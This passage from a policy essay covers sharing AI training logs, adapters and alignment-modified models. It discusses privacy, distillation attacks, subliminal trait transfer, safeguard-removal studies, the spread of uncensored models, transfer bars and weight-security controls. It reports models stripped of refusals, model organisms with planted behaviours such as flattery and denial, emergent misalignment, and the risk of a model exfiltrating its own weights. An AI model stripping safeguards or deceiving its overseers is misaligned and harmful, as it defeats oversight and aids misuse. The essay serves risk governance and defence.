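The opinion does not mention adapters, but its reasoning also applies to them because they are products of training. An adapter can be large enough to store passages of its training text word for word. Suppose a team trains the 414 MB adapter from the earlier example on 6,000 customer chats of about 4 KB each. The chats total 24 MB, so the adapter file is about 17 times the size of its training text.

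The EDPB also wants the assessment to consider direct access to the model. A recipient who holds the adapter and the base model faces none of a host's filters or limits, so the sender should test the pair without them. For example, the sender can give the adapted model the first half of a logged message, check whether it completes the rest, and repeat the test with the base model alone. If only the adapted model produces a customer's address, the address almost certainly came from the logs. If the test recovers no logged data, that is weaker evidence that none can be recovered, because the recipient will have more time and may have better methods later.

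If the sender can demonstrate that the adapter is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. Otherwise, the recipient also has duties. If it deploys the adapter, it should assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, considering the source of the data and any finding by a regulator or court. The sender can save time by attaching a note that states where the logs came from and the legal basis for training on them.

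### Customers' secrets

A business customer's log may contain source code, a draft contract or passwords an employee pasted in with an error message. It often also contains the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions the customer wrote for its own product. This material may not identify anyone, so a privacy tool can leave it in the log.

Software can find most passwords and access keys because they have recognisable formats. Any key it finds should be cancelled as well as deleted from the log, since there may be other copies. A reference to an unannounced merger has no such format, so only someone who knows the business can recognise it. This is a good reason to ask the customer before sharing its conversations, and to leave them out if the customer is slow to answer.

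Test logs often have this problem, although they shouldn't. Testers like realistic prompts, and the quickest way to get one is to copy a real support ticket.

### Hazardous answers from safety tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has proposed rules for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers:

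| Tier | Who may see the information | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, public benchmark results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques used to enhance the model |
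| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, and government agencies where appropriate | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The tier can change with the test result. Developers would normally publish the name of the model they tested, but should withhold it if the test exposed an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim.

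The forum assigned tiers to kinds of information, and a transcript usually mixes several kinds. It might open with a harmless task (tier 1), continue with an unusual method of questioning (tier 2), and finish with a prompt that reliably defeats the model's refusals (tier 3). The whole transcript should take the strictest tier that applies to any part of it, unless a biologist can cleanly remove the more sensitive parts. Removing the answer alone is often not enough, since the questions can reveal the threat model.

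The forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. That works for a hosted model, but with an open-weight model the prompt still works on every unpatched copy, so neither a patch nor the end of the waiting period is a good reason to release the transcript.

The tiers came from discussions among the forum's member firms, which have commercial reasons to keep some of this information private. The forum acknowledges disagreement, notably over enhancement techniques, which many experts would publish. It offers no data on whether withholding information has prevented harm, and such data would be hard to collect. Still, the tiers are a better starting point for classifying logs than the word "hazardous".

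### Training a copy from the answers

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers, and developers do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In the simplest form they collect prompts x and the teacher's answers y, then adjust the student's weights θ to reduce

loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. The only ingredients are prompts and answers, and a prompt log is a list of exactly those.

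In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

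The disclosures grew over the year. In September, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens (fragments of words) since late 2024. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and favours the export controls that its account supports. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a student model learned from them. But the three US agencies reached a similar conclusion about who was involved, and went further by describing distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

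A firm whose 500 employees each send ten prompts a day collects 150,000 exchanges in 30 working days, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. DeepSeek chose its prompts to draw out particular skills, so each exchange was probably more useful for training a model than an office worker's request to shorten an email. Logs from a software team or from a test of hard reasoning problems would be closer in usefulness to DeepSeek's.

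Someone who uses a shared log to copy a model also avoids the defences against copying. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts arriving in bulk from coordinated accounts, but a person who already has a file of answers doesn't need to send any prompts. ClawBeat reports that some of the campaigns bought users' transcripts from resellers. Before sharing a large log from a closed model, the sender can make it less useful for copying by sharing only a sample, removing the model's written reasoning (which several of the campaigns sought) or supplying scores instead of answers. The sender should separately check the contract terms on the use of outputs.

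The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Outside evaluators also tend to send numerous, repetitive prompts. If a provider mistakes an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator's logs may misrepresent the model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A log can also be dangerous when a reader would find nothing harmful in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student, starting from the same GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl about 12% of the time, and the student did so over 60% of the time.

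In a second experiment, the researchers made the teacher broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. First-order algebra suggests why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the untrained student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η to close that gap moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this move with the teacher's own change is

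Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. With a different base model, the student has a different J and the guarantee is gone.

The experiments are limited because the tasks were artificial and every training example came from one teacher model, whereas an everyday log may mix outputs from several models. The researchers also could not predict which traits would transfer. The algebra covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands.

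For logs from an alignment-modified model, though, the result undermines the usual remedy, because the remaining answers may still carry the trait after a reviewer deletes every bad one. The condition of a shared base model is also easy to meet, because researchers often build model organisms on popular open-weight models that thousands of others fine-tune. Such a log should keep the classification level of the model that produced it, carry a label that prohibits training on it, and not be shared with anyone likely to fine-tune the same base model. Reading the log seems less risky than training on it, because the trait did not transfer when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead.

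### Sorting 5,000 test transcripts

Suppose a fictional company has built a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model, and a university asks for the transcripts of its safety tests. The university fine-tunes the same base model for its own research. There are 5,000 transcripts, and the company sorts them with the quickest question first:

| Question | Transcripts examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
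| Did an alignment-modified model produce it? | 5,000 | 1,200 withheld, from a version trained to flatter users and deny it |
| Does it contain a hazardous answer or a working way past the refusals? | 3,800 | 300 withheld |
| Does it contain personal data or a customer's secret? | 3,500 | 2,600 shareable, 900 sent for redaction |
| After redaction, could someone still identify a person or recognise the secret? | 900 | 860 shareable after redaction, 40 withheld |

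The result is 2,600 transcripts that can be shared as they are, 860 that can be shared after redaction and 1,540 that are withheld. Reviewers can answer the first question from the register without opening a file. The last 40 withheld transcripts are cases like the island vet's, where removing enough to protect her would leave nothing worth reading.

The company then reviews the 3,460 outgoing transcripts as a set. The *AuditBench* training data had 3,000 transcripts showing each behaviour, so if most of the outgoing transcripts demonstrated one valuable skill, they might be enough to copy it. In that case, the company would send a smaller sample. Here the subjects vary widely, so the company removes only the written reasoning.

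Reviewers also need to estimate how many bad transcripts the software missed. If they read a random 300 of the 2,600 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (the rule of thumb is 3/n, where n is the sample size). That still allows for up to about 26 mistakes. The company might accept that risk for stray first names but not for instructions on growing a pathogen, so a specialist should read every transcript from the biology tests, including those the software passed.

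The company should send the university a short note with the files, giving the number of transcripts withheld for each reason and the overall scores for all 5,000. Because the company has removed the worst answers, a failure rate calculated from the remaining 3,460 would make the assistant look safer than the tests found. The note corrects this without releasing any withheld text. If a biologist at the university needs the 300 hazardous transcripts, the company can treat that as a separate request under the forum's second or third tier.

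## Why models with altered alignment may be barred from transfer

An organisation can review most transfers case by case. For alignment-modified artefacts, it may decide in advance that the answer is no. The argument for such a bar goes like this:

1. The base model already contains dangerous knowledge.
2. Its safeguards keep most of that knowledge from users.
3. The altered artefact removes this barrier for anyone who holds it.
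4. Nobody can recall a copy.
5. Therefore the default should be no transfer.

This description fits well with both a helpful-only model and an adapter that removes refusals. It fits much less well with a model organism trained to flatter people, because flattery doesn't make any withheld capability available.

### The safety gap study

The first three premises are claims about how models behave, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI tested them together in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They compared models before and after removing their safeguards, using Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

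They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. As a further precaution, the researchers counted whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have gone on to refuse. To measure willingness, they put 1,111 openly harmful questions to each model, and a second model judged whether each answer complied. The product of the two rates is a rough measure of usable dangerous capability:

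usable capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = usable capability without safeguards − usable capability with safeguards

Removing the safeguards took only a short round of retraining. The table gives the biology results before and after that retraining. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and rounding can shift them by 0.01.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Usable capability | Safety gap |
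|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 81% | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
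| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

In ten of the eleven models, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Safety training had left the knowledge in place and changed only whether the models would share it, which is premise 1. The pattern was the same in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the gaps for the 405-billion-parameter model were 0.59 and 0.51.

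A second removal method, which needs no retraining, had a larger effect on most of the models where it worked. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's compliance to 99% and the gap to 0.66. Altering a model also does not necessarily damage it. Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions scored 98% for quality after this method, compared with 97% for the original model and 84% after retraining.

The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models grow. Usable capability without safeguards rises with size throughout the Llama family, but the gap is smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion because the two 70B originals already answered many harmful questions. The smallest Qwen model hardly refused anything before retraining, and retraining made it less accurate and less compliant. A small gap can therefore mean that the original was already unsafe, so a reviewer should look at the altered model's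 score as well as the gap.

The multiple-choice test is a weak proxy for real danger. Random guessing gets 25% of answers right, which inflates the scores of small models most. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero lowers the altered 1B model's score from 0.33 to 0.25 and the altered 405B model's only from 0.68 to 0.64, so scores still rise with model size. A more serious problem is that picking the right letter is much easier than writing instructions that work. The two rates also come from different sets of questions. If a model knows less about the harmful questions than about the harmless ones, the product of the rates overstates what it can do, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A shorter account of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), notes that the datasets are deliberately small and may not reveal a model's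 full dangerous capability, which would make the result an underestimate. The study is good evidence that safeguards suppress knowledge without deleting it, but little evidence of how much that knowledge would help someone in a laboratory.

### Newer models and weaker safeguards

Both model families in the study date from 2024, but later tests also found that safeguards can be removed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that their developers had specially hardened. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack.

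The counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models in a pilot. Two were stripped versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests.

The same pilot gives less support to premise 2, the claim that safeguards hold most of the knowledge back. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% included a warning that the request was dangerous but still answered it. When testers kept the technical content the same but claimed to be researchers instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The testers asked each question only once, so a user who kept trying after a refusal would probably get further.

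Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a clearer exception. Before the company published the weights in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing institutes, examined the hosted version. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. The model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. A version with its refusals removed would add little, because the original already attempts these tasks. There would therefore be no cybersecurity reason to bar the altered version while publishing the original.

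So premise 2 holds for some models and some subjects, and a reviewer has to test it for each model. It is strongest for closed models, whose providers add filters and account checks to the model's own refusals. Someone who obtained a helpful-only version of such a model would face none of these barriers.

Premise 1 also has exceptions. Some developers now remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly than other methods, though it describes protections for open-weight models as immature overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such protections are still hard to evaluate reliably. Where filtering has worked, an adapter that only removes refusals exposes much less. But an adapter that supplies the knowledge the base model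 lacks becomes more dangerous.

### How altered copies spread

Premise 4 is the best supported. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces what happens to open-weight models on Hugging Face after someone deliberately removes their safety behaviour. The researchers found 3,471 of these altered models from January 2024 to March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Most of the people who altered the models did not make the copies. One producer published 192 altered models, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them.

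An account that had published 936 of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. Other accounts still had their own copies, some in different formats, and a second registry that Hugging Face doesn't control also carried versions. A laboratory that regretted publishing an altered model would face the same problem with copies held elsewhere.

### If an equal is already public

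These numbers also support the best-known objection to the bar, which is that withholding one more altered model may change nothing when thousands can already be downloaded for free. An earlier count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used different criteria, found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. CTC Sentinel reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of publication.

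A model by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps to show how far the objection reaches. Suppose an actor who is refused an artefact finds an adequate substitute after a random wait that averages 1/λ. If the artefact's usefulness to that actor is q, releasing it today gives the actor an expected extra capability at time t of

ΔC = q·e^(−λt)

The exponential is the chance that the actor would still have no substitute at that time. If a substitute takes a week to find on average, release adds only 2% of q after four weeks. This resembles the case of an adapter that strips the safeguards from a popular open-weight model. If a substitute takes two years to find, release adds 96% of q, which resembles the case of a helpful-only version of a closed model that nobody outside the company has.

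Commey built this model for ordinary releases and assumed that the chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. The model also treats substitutes as either adequate or useless, though real ones vary in quality. CTC Sentinel notes that removing a model's safeguards can degrade its performance, and Hossain and colleagues found that some attacks produce models that seem to comply with any request but can no longer provide the help requested. A version made by an experienced laboratory might work better than the public ones. Convenience also matters. 10a Labs found that applications built on uncensored models began to increase in mid-2025, months before an automated tool caused a surge in the number of models. The growth coincided with a registry that made the models easy to install. A well-made, easily installed version from a known laboratory could therefore make a difference, even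 though one more obscure checkpoint probably would not.

The objection therefore holds against barring the transfer of stripped versions of widely used open-weight models, provided someone has checked that the public versions are as good. It fails when the base model is closed or when the alteration adds a skill that public models lack.

Attackers can also strip a closed model's safeguards if its provider sells fine-tuning, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness. But the provider still holds the altered version and can delete it.

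### Checking other people's research

Withholding altered models makes it harder to catch mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues published their 56 model organisms because earlier work had produced only a handful, too few to support general conclusions about which auditing methods work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how other researchers tested 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show that behaviour more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. Anyone who had used the other six to compare auditing methods would want to know that the hidden behaviour was weaker or less distinctive than documented.

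Published weights have also helped researchers expose overconfidence elsewhere. Researchers who proposed ways to harden open models often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. Five teams had released the weights of their hardened models, so Hossain and colleagues could attack those models directly. But these models had strengthened safeguards, and a bar on alignment-modified artefacts would not cover them.

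Testers do not always need a copy of a model to check it. They can send trigger prompts to a hosted model and count the answers, so query access would have been enough for the audit of the 13 model organisms. Methods that fine-tune the suspect model or examine its internal workings need more than query access, but the owner can sometimes run them on its own machines.

Another alternative to transferring altered weights is to publish the training recipe, so that other researchers can reproduce the alteration themselves. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave across many subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports fine-tuning 12 open models to look for the effect, which appeared consistently in only two. The study found that the effect was less general than it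 had seemed, without needing anyone else's altered weights.

But repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a defect in the original model. If a second team trains its own version and gets a different result, it can't tell which model was faulty. For a stripped or dangerous model, the recipe can also be as hazardous as the weights. Training examples that teach a model to design pathogens, for instance, should be withheld too. Withholding the weights and publishing the recipe works best for planted flaws, where publishing the weights would also do the least harm.

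### Whether secrecy favours large laboratories

A company with its own frontier model can make a helpful-only version, but a university group has to get one from a company. If every company refuses to share, research on the most capable altered models will happen only inside those companies. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, used a helpful-only version of Claude to write the chat transcripts that gave many of their models their behaviours. They released the finished models, the training data and the code, but do not list the helpful-only Claude among the released items. Outsiders can train on the same transcripts, but they would need a different model to write new ones by the same method.

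Commey counts this among the costs of controlled access, which can shut out users through price or eligibility rules and expose their prompts to the provider. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues generally favour restraint, but they too warn that naive restrictions could keep out the people who would find flaws. They add that concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable if those firms prove irresponsible.

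The companies' stated views are also hard to take at face value, because each company's position suits its business. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models and Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face as favouring open ones.

Still, the objection is mainly about who gets access, and an organisation can answer much of it without transferring the weights. A developer that bars the transfer of its helpful-only model could let outside researchers query it and report unflattering results, and could publish the rules for who qualifies. If it does none of this, critics have good reason to suspect that the bar protects the company more than the public.

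In 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify government restrictions on the weights of open models in general. This does not imply that a laboratory should publish a model after removing its safeguards.

### What research teams have done

Whether developers and researchers release an altered model depends roughly on how dangerous the alteration is. OpenAI withheld the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained for worst-case harm, while Sheshadri and colleagues published models whose planted behaviours include flattery, self-promotion and invented citations. They said they wanted to turn alignment auditing into a quantitative science, in which groups can compare methods on the same models. They built their models on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, which anyone could already download.

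Dombrowski and colleagues released the harmful questions from their study without answers, to avoid spreading dangerous information. However, they also released the software that removes the safeguards, so that developers could measure the gap in their own models and would have a reason to build stronger protections. This makes it easier for others to produce the stripped models that a transfer bar is meant to contain. The techniques come from earlier published work, but packaging them in a convenient form can still increase their use. 10a Labs found that production of stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release of the automated tool.

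Teams also withhold weights that they do not treat as dangerous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on detecting truthfulness from a model's internal workings, came with code and aggregate results but no weights or adapters. The note on its release discusses the different licences of the base models. The absence of released weights is therefore poor evidence that a team judged its model unsafe, and others can learn from current practice only if teams record their reasons.

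### Six kinds of altered artefact

Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on two facts: who already has the base model, and what the alteration does.

| Alteration | Closed base model | Open-weight base model |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a safeguard | Strong case for a bar, since outsiders have no equal | Weak case if equally good stripped versions are public; stronger for a new or unusually capable model |
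| Adds a dangerous skill | Strongest case, since both the base and the skill are secret | Strong case, since the adapter supplies the missing skill to anyone with the base |
| Plants a harmless flaw | The base weights justify withholding the model; the flaw adds little | Good candidate for publication, once tests show that the safeguards survived |

The top left cell can change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Public models may therefore soon match a helpful-only version of an old closed model, although the owner may still want to protect that version as a trade secret.

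The "harmless" label in the bottom row needs testing, because retraining can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. Dombrowski and colleagues also retrained models on 1,000 examples with safe answers, many of which were polite refusals of harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B's compliance with dangerous biology questions still rose from 18% to 66%. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0% to 86%, more than after the retraining that was meant to remove its safeguards. A researcher who trains a model to flatter people could easily weaken its refusals too. *AuditBench* needs extra caution because a model without refusals wrote both the ordinary conversations in its transcripts and the ones that show the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report checking their models for unintended behaviours.

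Some planted flaws could also be misused. A model with a secret loyalty to one country makes a good test for auditors, but someone could rename it and pass it off as a normal model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models an instruction saying they were PRISM-4, a fictitious model, and trained them to show the planted behaviours in that role. This probably makes the behaviours less likely to appear by accident in other uses, though it would not stop someone who set out to trigger them.

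### An absolute bar or a presumption

An absolute bar would prohibit any alignment-modified artefact from leaving the organisation. The rule is easy to administer, and researchers facing a conference deadline cannot negotiate an exception. But its drawbacks are greatest for the least dangerous artefacts. It would have kept all 56 *AuditBench* models in-house, so nobody outside would have learned that some of them did not behave as described. It also gives people a reason to avoid the "alignment-modified" label. For example, a team that wants to share an adapter that weakens refusals may describe it as a change of style.

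Under a presumption against transfer, a transfer is refused unless the person requesting it can show that it should be allowed. This allows useful models to be released, but each exception makes the next one easier to argue for, and a mistaken exception, unlike a mistaken refusal, can't be reversed. Wasil and colleagues advise giving weight to this asymmetry. The asymmetry alone would rule out every open-weight release, so it can't settle the matter, but it does justify putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the transfer. Commey similarly treats irreversibility as one drawback among several, and finds that each of the four release policies in his model is best under some assumptions.

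Several proposals fall between unrestricted release and prohibition. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach that ties each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and defers it where safe access isn't possible. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights should go only to verified users for approved purposes. Wasil and colleagues propose a review board drawn from safety and security staff. They also suggest that researchers deposit sensitive findings in a private, time-stamped repository and share them on request, so that a team can prove it made a finding first without publishing it. None of these proposals comes with evidence that reviewers would make good decisions, and a weak board could be worse than a simple prohibition.

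The six cases suggest using both an absolute bar and a presumption against transfer. An absolute bar is reasonable for artefacts with an added dangerous skill and for helpful-only versions of closed models that have no public equivalent, since a single mistake could do great harm and outside testers can usually work through access instead. A presumption against transfer suits the rest. To overturn it, the requester should show that access would not meet the need, and that the artefact either has a public equivalent or does not weaken the safeguards.

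Suppose a university asks for an adapter that makes Llama 3.3 70B flatter its users. The owner runs the harmful biology questions on the base model with and without the adapter. If compliance stays near the original 18%, the flaw is probably as harmless as it looks, and the request can proceed to the later checks. If compliance rises to 66%, the adapter has removed a safeguard, even if its makers didn't intend that, and the owner should judge it by the top row of the table.

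## Applying and enforcing a non-transferable mark

Suppose the flattery adapter fails its test, raising compliance with dangerous biology questions to 66%, and its owner decides that it must not leave the organisation. Several colleagues may already have copies, and people who join next year will find the file without having heard of the decision. With a non-transferable mark, both groups can see that the adapter is restricted. Because the mark is only text, the organisation also needs technical barriers for people who miss or ignore it.

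### What the mark contains and where it goes

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Non-transferable, exceptions possible |
| Reason | Weakens refusals; test results in register entry A-117 |
| Owner | Research lead, with a named deputy |
| Review date | June 1, 2027 |
| Who may grant an exception | Heads of safety and security, jointly and in writing |
| Scope | This file and every merged, quantised or converted copy |

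The status should come from a short fixed list, so that software can act on it. An artefact under an absolute bar would be marked "non-transferable, no exceptions". The stated reason should be brief, because anyone who steals the file can read it. Exceptions should be granted to posts rather than named people, because people change jobs. If the review date passes without a review, the mark stays in force, so that an owner cannot release an artefact by forgetting about it.

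The register holds the authoritative version of the mark, and copies go in three other places. The first is the weight file's metadata, such as the header of a file in safetensors, a format many developers use to share weights. The second is the model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits, because a researcher is more likely to read it than a file header. The third is a tag on the storage folder, which permission software can check before it allows the weights to be copied. If the versions disagree, staff should follow the strictest until the owner corrects the others.

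### Similar labels in other fields

Neither OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nor the list of weight controls in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report uses the label "non-transferable". Both describe protections for weights in general. An organisation that adopts the label therefore has to define it, and two older systems offer useful wording.

Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol when they warn one another about attacks. Red information is for the individual recipients only, amber may circulate within their organisations and to clients who need it, green may go to the wider community, and clear has no limit. Only the source can permit wider sharing. The protocol is quick to apply, but no contract backs it, and it assumes that someone outside has already received the information. A non-transferable mark is stricter than red because no outsider should get even the first copy.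 Red fits an artefact sent to a named recipient under an exception.

Biologists sign material transfer agreements before they send each other cells or DNA. Under the uniform agreement that many American universities use, the recipient may not pass on the material, or its progeny (such as cells grown from it), without the provider's consent. If the recipient makes something new that incorporates the material, the recipient owns the new thing, but the provider keeps its rights in the original material it contains. A quantised copy of a model resembles progeny, and a merged model resembles something new that incorporates the material. This wording suits an agreement with an outside recipient, but inside one organisation there is no second party to sign, so the scope field has to set these terms instead.

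### Restricted stores and separately held keys

A label restrains only those who read it. Someone who never opens the model card can copy the file with one command.

The simplest barrier is to keep the file where few people can reach it. RAND recommends storing weights on secure servers, never on local devices, and granting access by role. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures describes a stricter arrangement, in which an employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. For a marked artefact, the approval screen could display the mark beside the justification. This control depends on the approver reading each request, and someone who handles twenty a day will probably stop doing so.

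Encryption protects a copied file if the key is stored elsewhere. The storage server holds the encrypted weights and a separate service holds the key. A program that needs the model requests the key from that service, which checks the user's permission and records the request. This also helps with deletion, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any on a forgotten backup tape.

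Under the EU Code's security appendix, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies should encrypt weights with at least 256-bit security and store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold keys securely. They should decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory.

But a processor needs the decrypted numbers to run the model, so an administrator of that machine could copy them out of its memory. Confidential computing narrows this gap:

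1. The processor sets aside a region of memory that the machine's administrator cannot read.
2. It computes a hash of the program in that region and signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
3. The key service compares the hash with its list of approved programs and sends the decryption key only if it finds a match.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected region.

The Code calls for this "as appropriate". It works well for a fixed program that answers prompts. It is harder to use for research, because every edit to the code changes the hash, and approving a general-purpose programming environment would let its user print the weights. Since most marked artefacts exist for research, the owner could let most users send prompts through an approved program and reserve direct access for the few projects that need it.

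### Why a limit sized for full weights misses an adapter

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. In 2025 it called this control preliminary and experimental, and said it could "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". In its February 2026 report, the company still explained the limit by the size of the weights, which it described as "multi-terabyte".

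The arithmetic shows what that leaves out. If a file has S bytes and the security team needs time T to notice a theft, the highest safe rate is

R = S / T

A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 2 TB. To make its theft last 48 hours, the organisation would cap outgoing traffic at about 11.6 MB per second. Smaller files leave much sooner under the same cap:

| File | Size | Time to leave at 11.6 MB per second |
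|---|---|---|
| Full weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 48 hours |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 12 hours |
| Llama 3 70B at 16 bits | 141 GB | 3.4 hours |
| Rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 70B | 414 MB | 36 seconds |

Making the adapter take 48 hours to transfer out would require a cap of 2.4 kB per second, at which a one-megabyte email attachment would take seven minutes to send. An alert on daily totals would be no better, because the adapter is only 0.04% of the 1 TB allowed out each day under the 1 TB daily cap.

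Protecting an adapter therefore means controlling where data can go. Machines that hold marked artefacts should be able to make only those outside connections that are on an approved list. OpenAI reports that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments) that restrict outgoing traffic by default. After an incident involving Hugging Face, the company further isolated its riskier research workloads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a design in which compromising a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to open a route to the internet. These barriers apply to AI agents as well as staff. The EU Code, for instance, calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights.

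### Checks on upload tools

Accidental transfers are more likely to happen through an everyday tool, such as a command that publishes a whole folder to Hugging Face. Blocking the site would prevent such uploads but also stop researchers from downloading public models. One solution is to let every machine download from the site but allow uploads only from a single release server.

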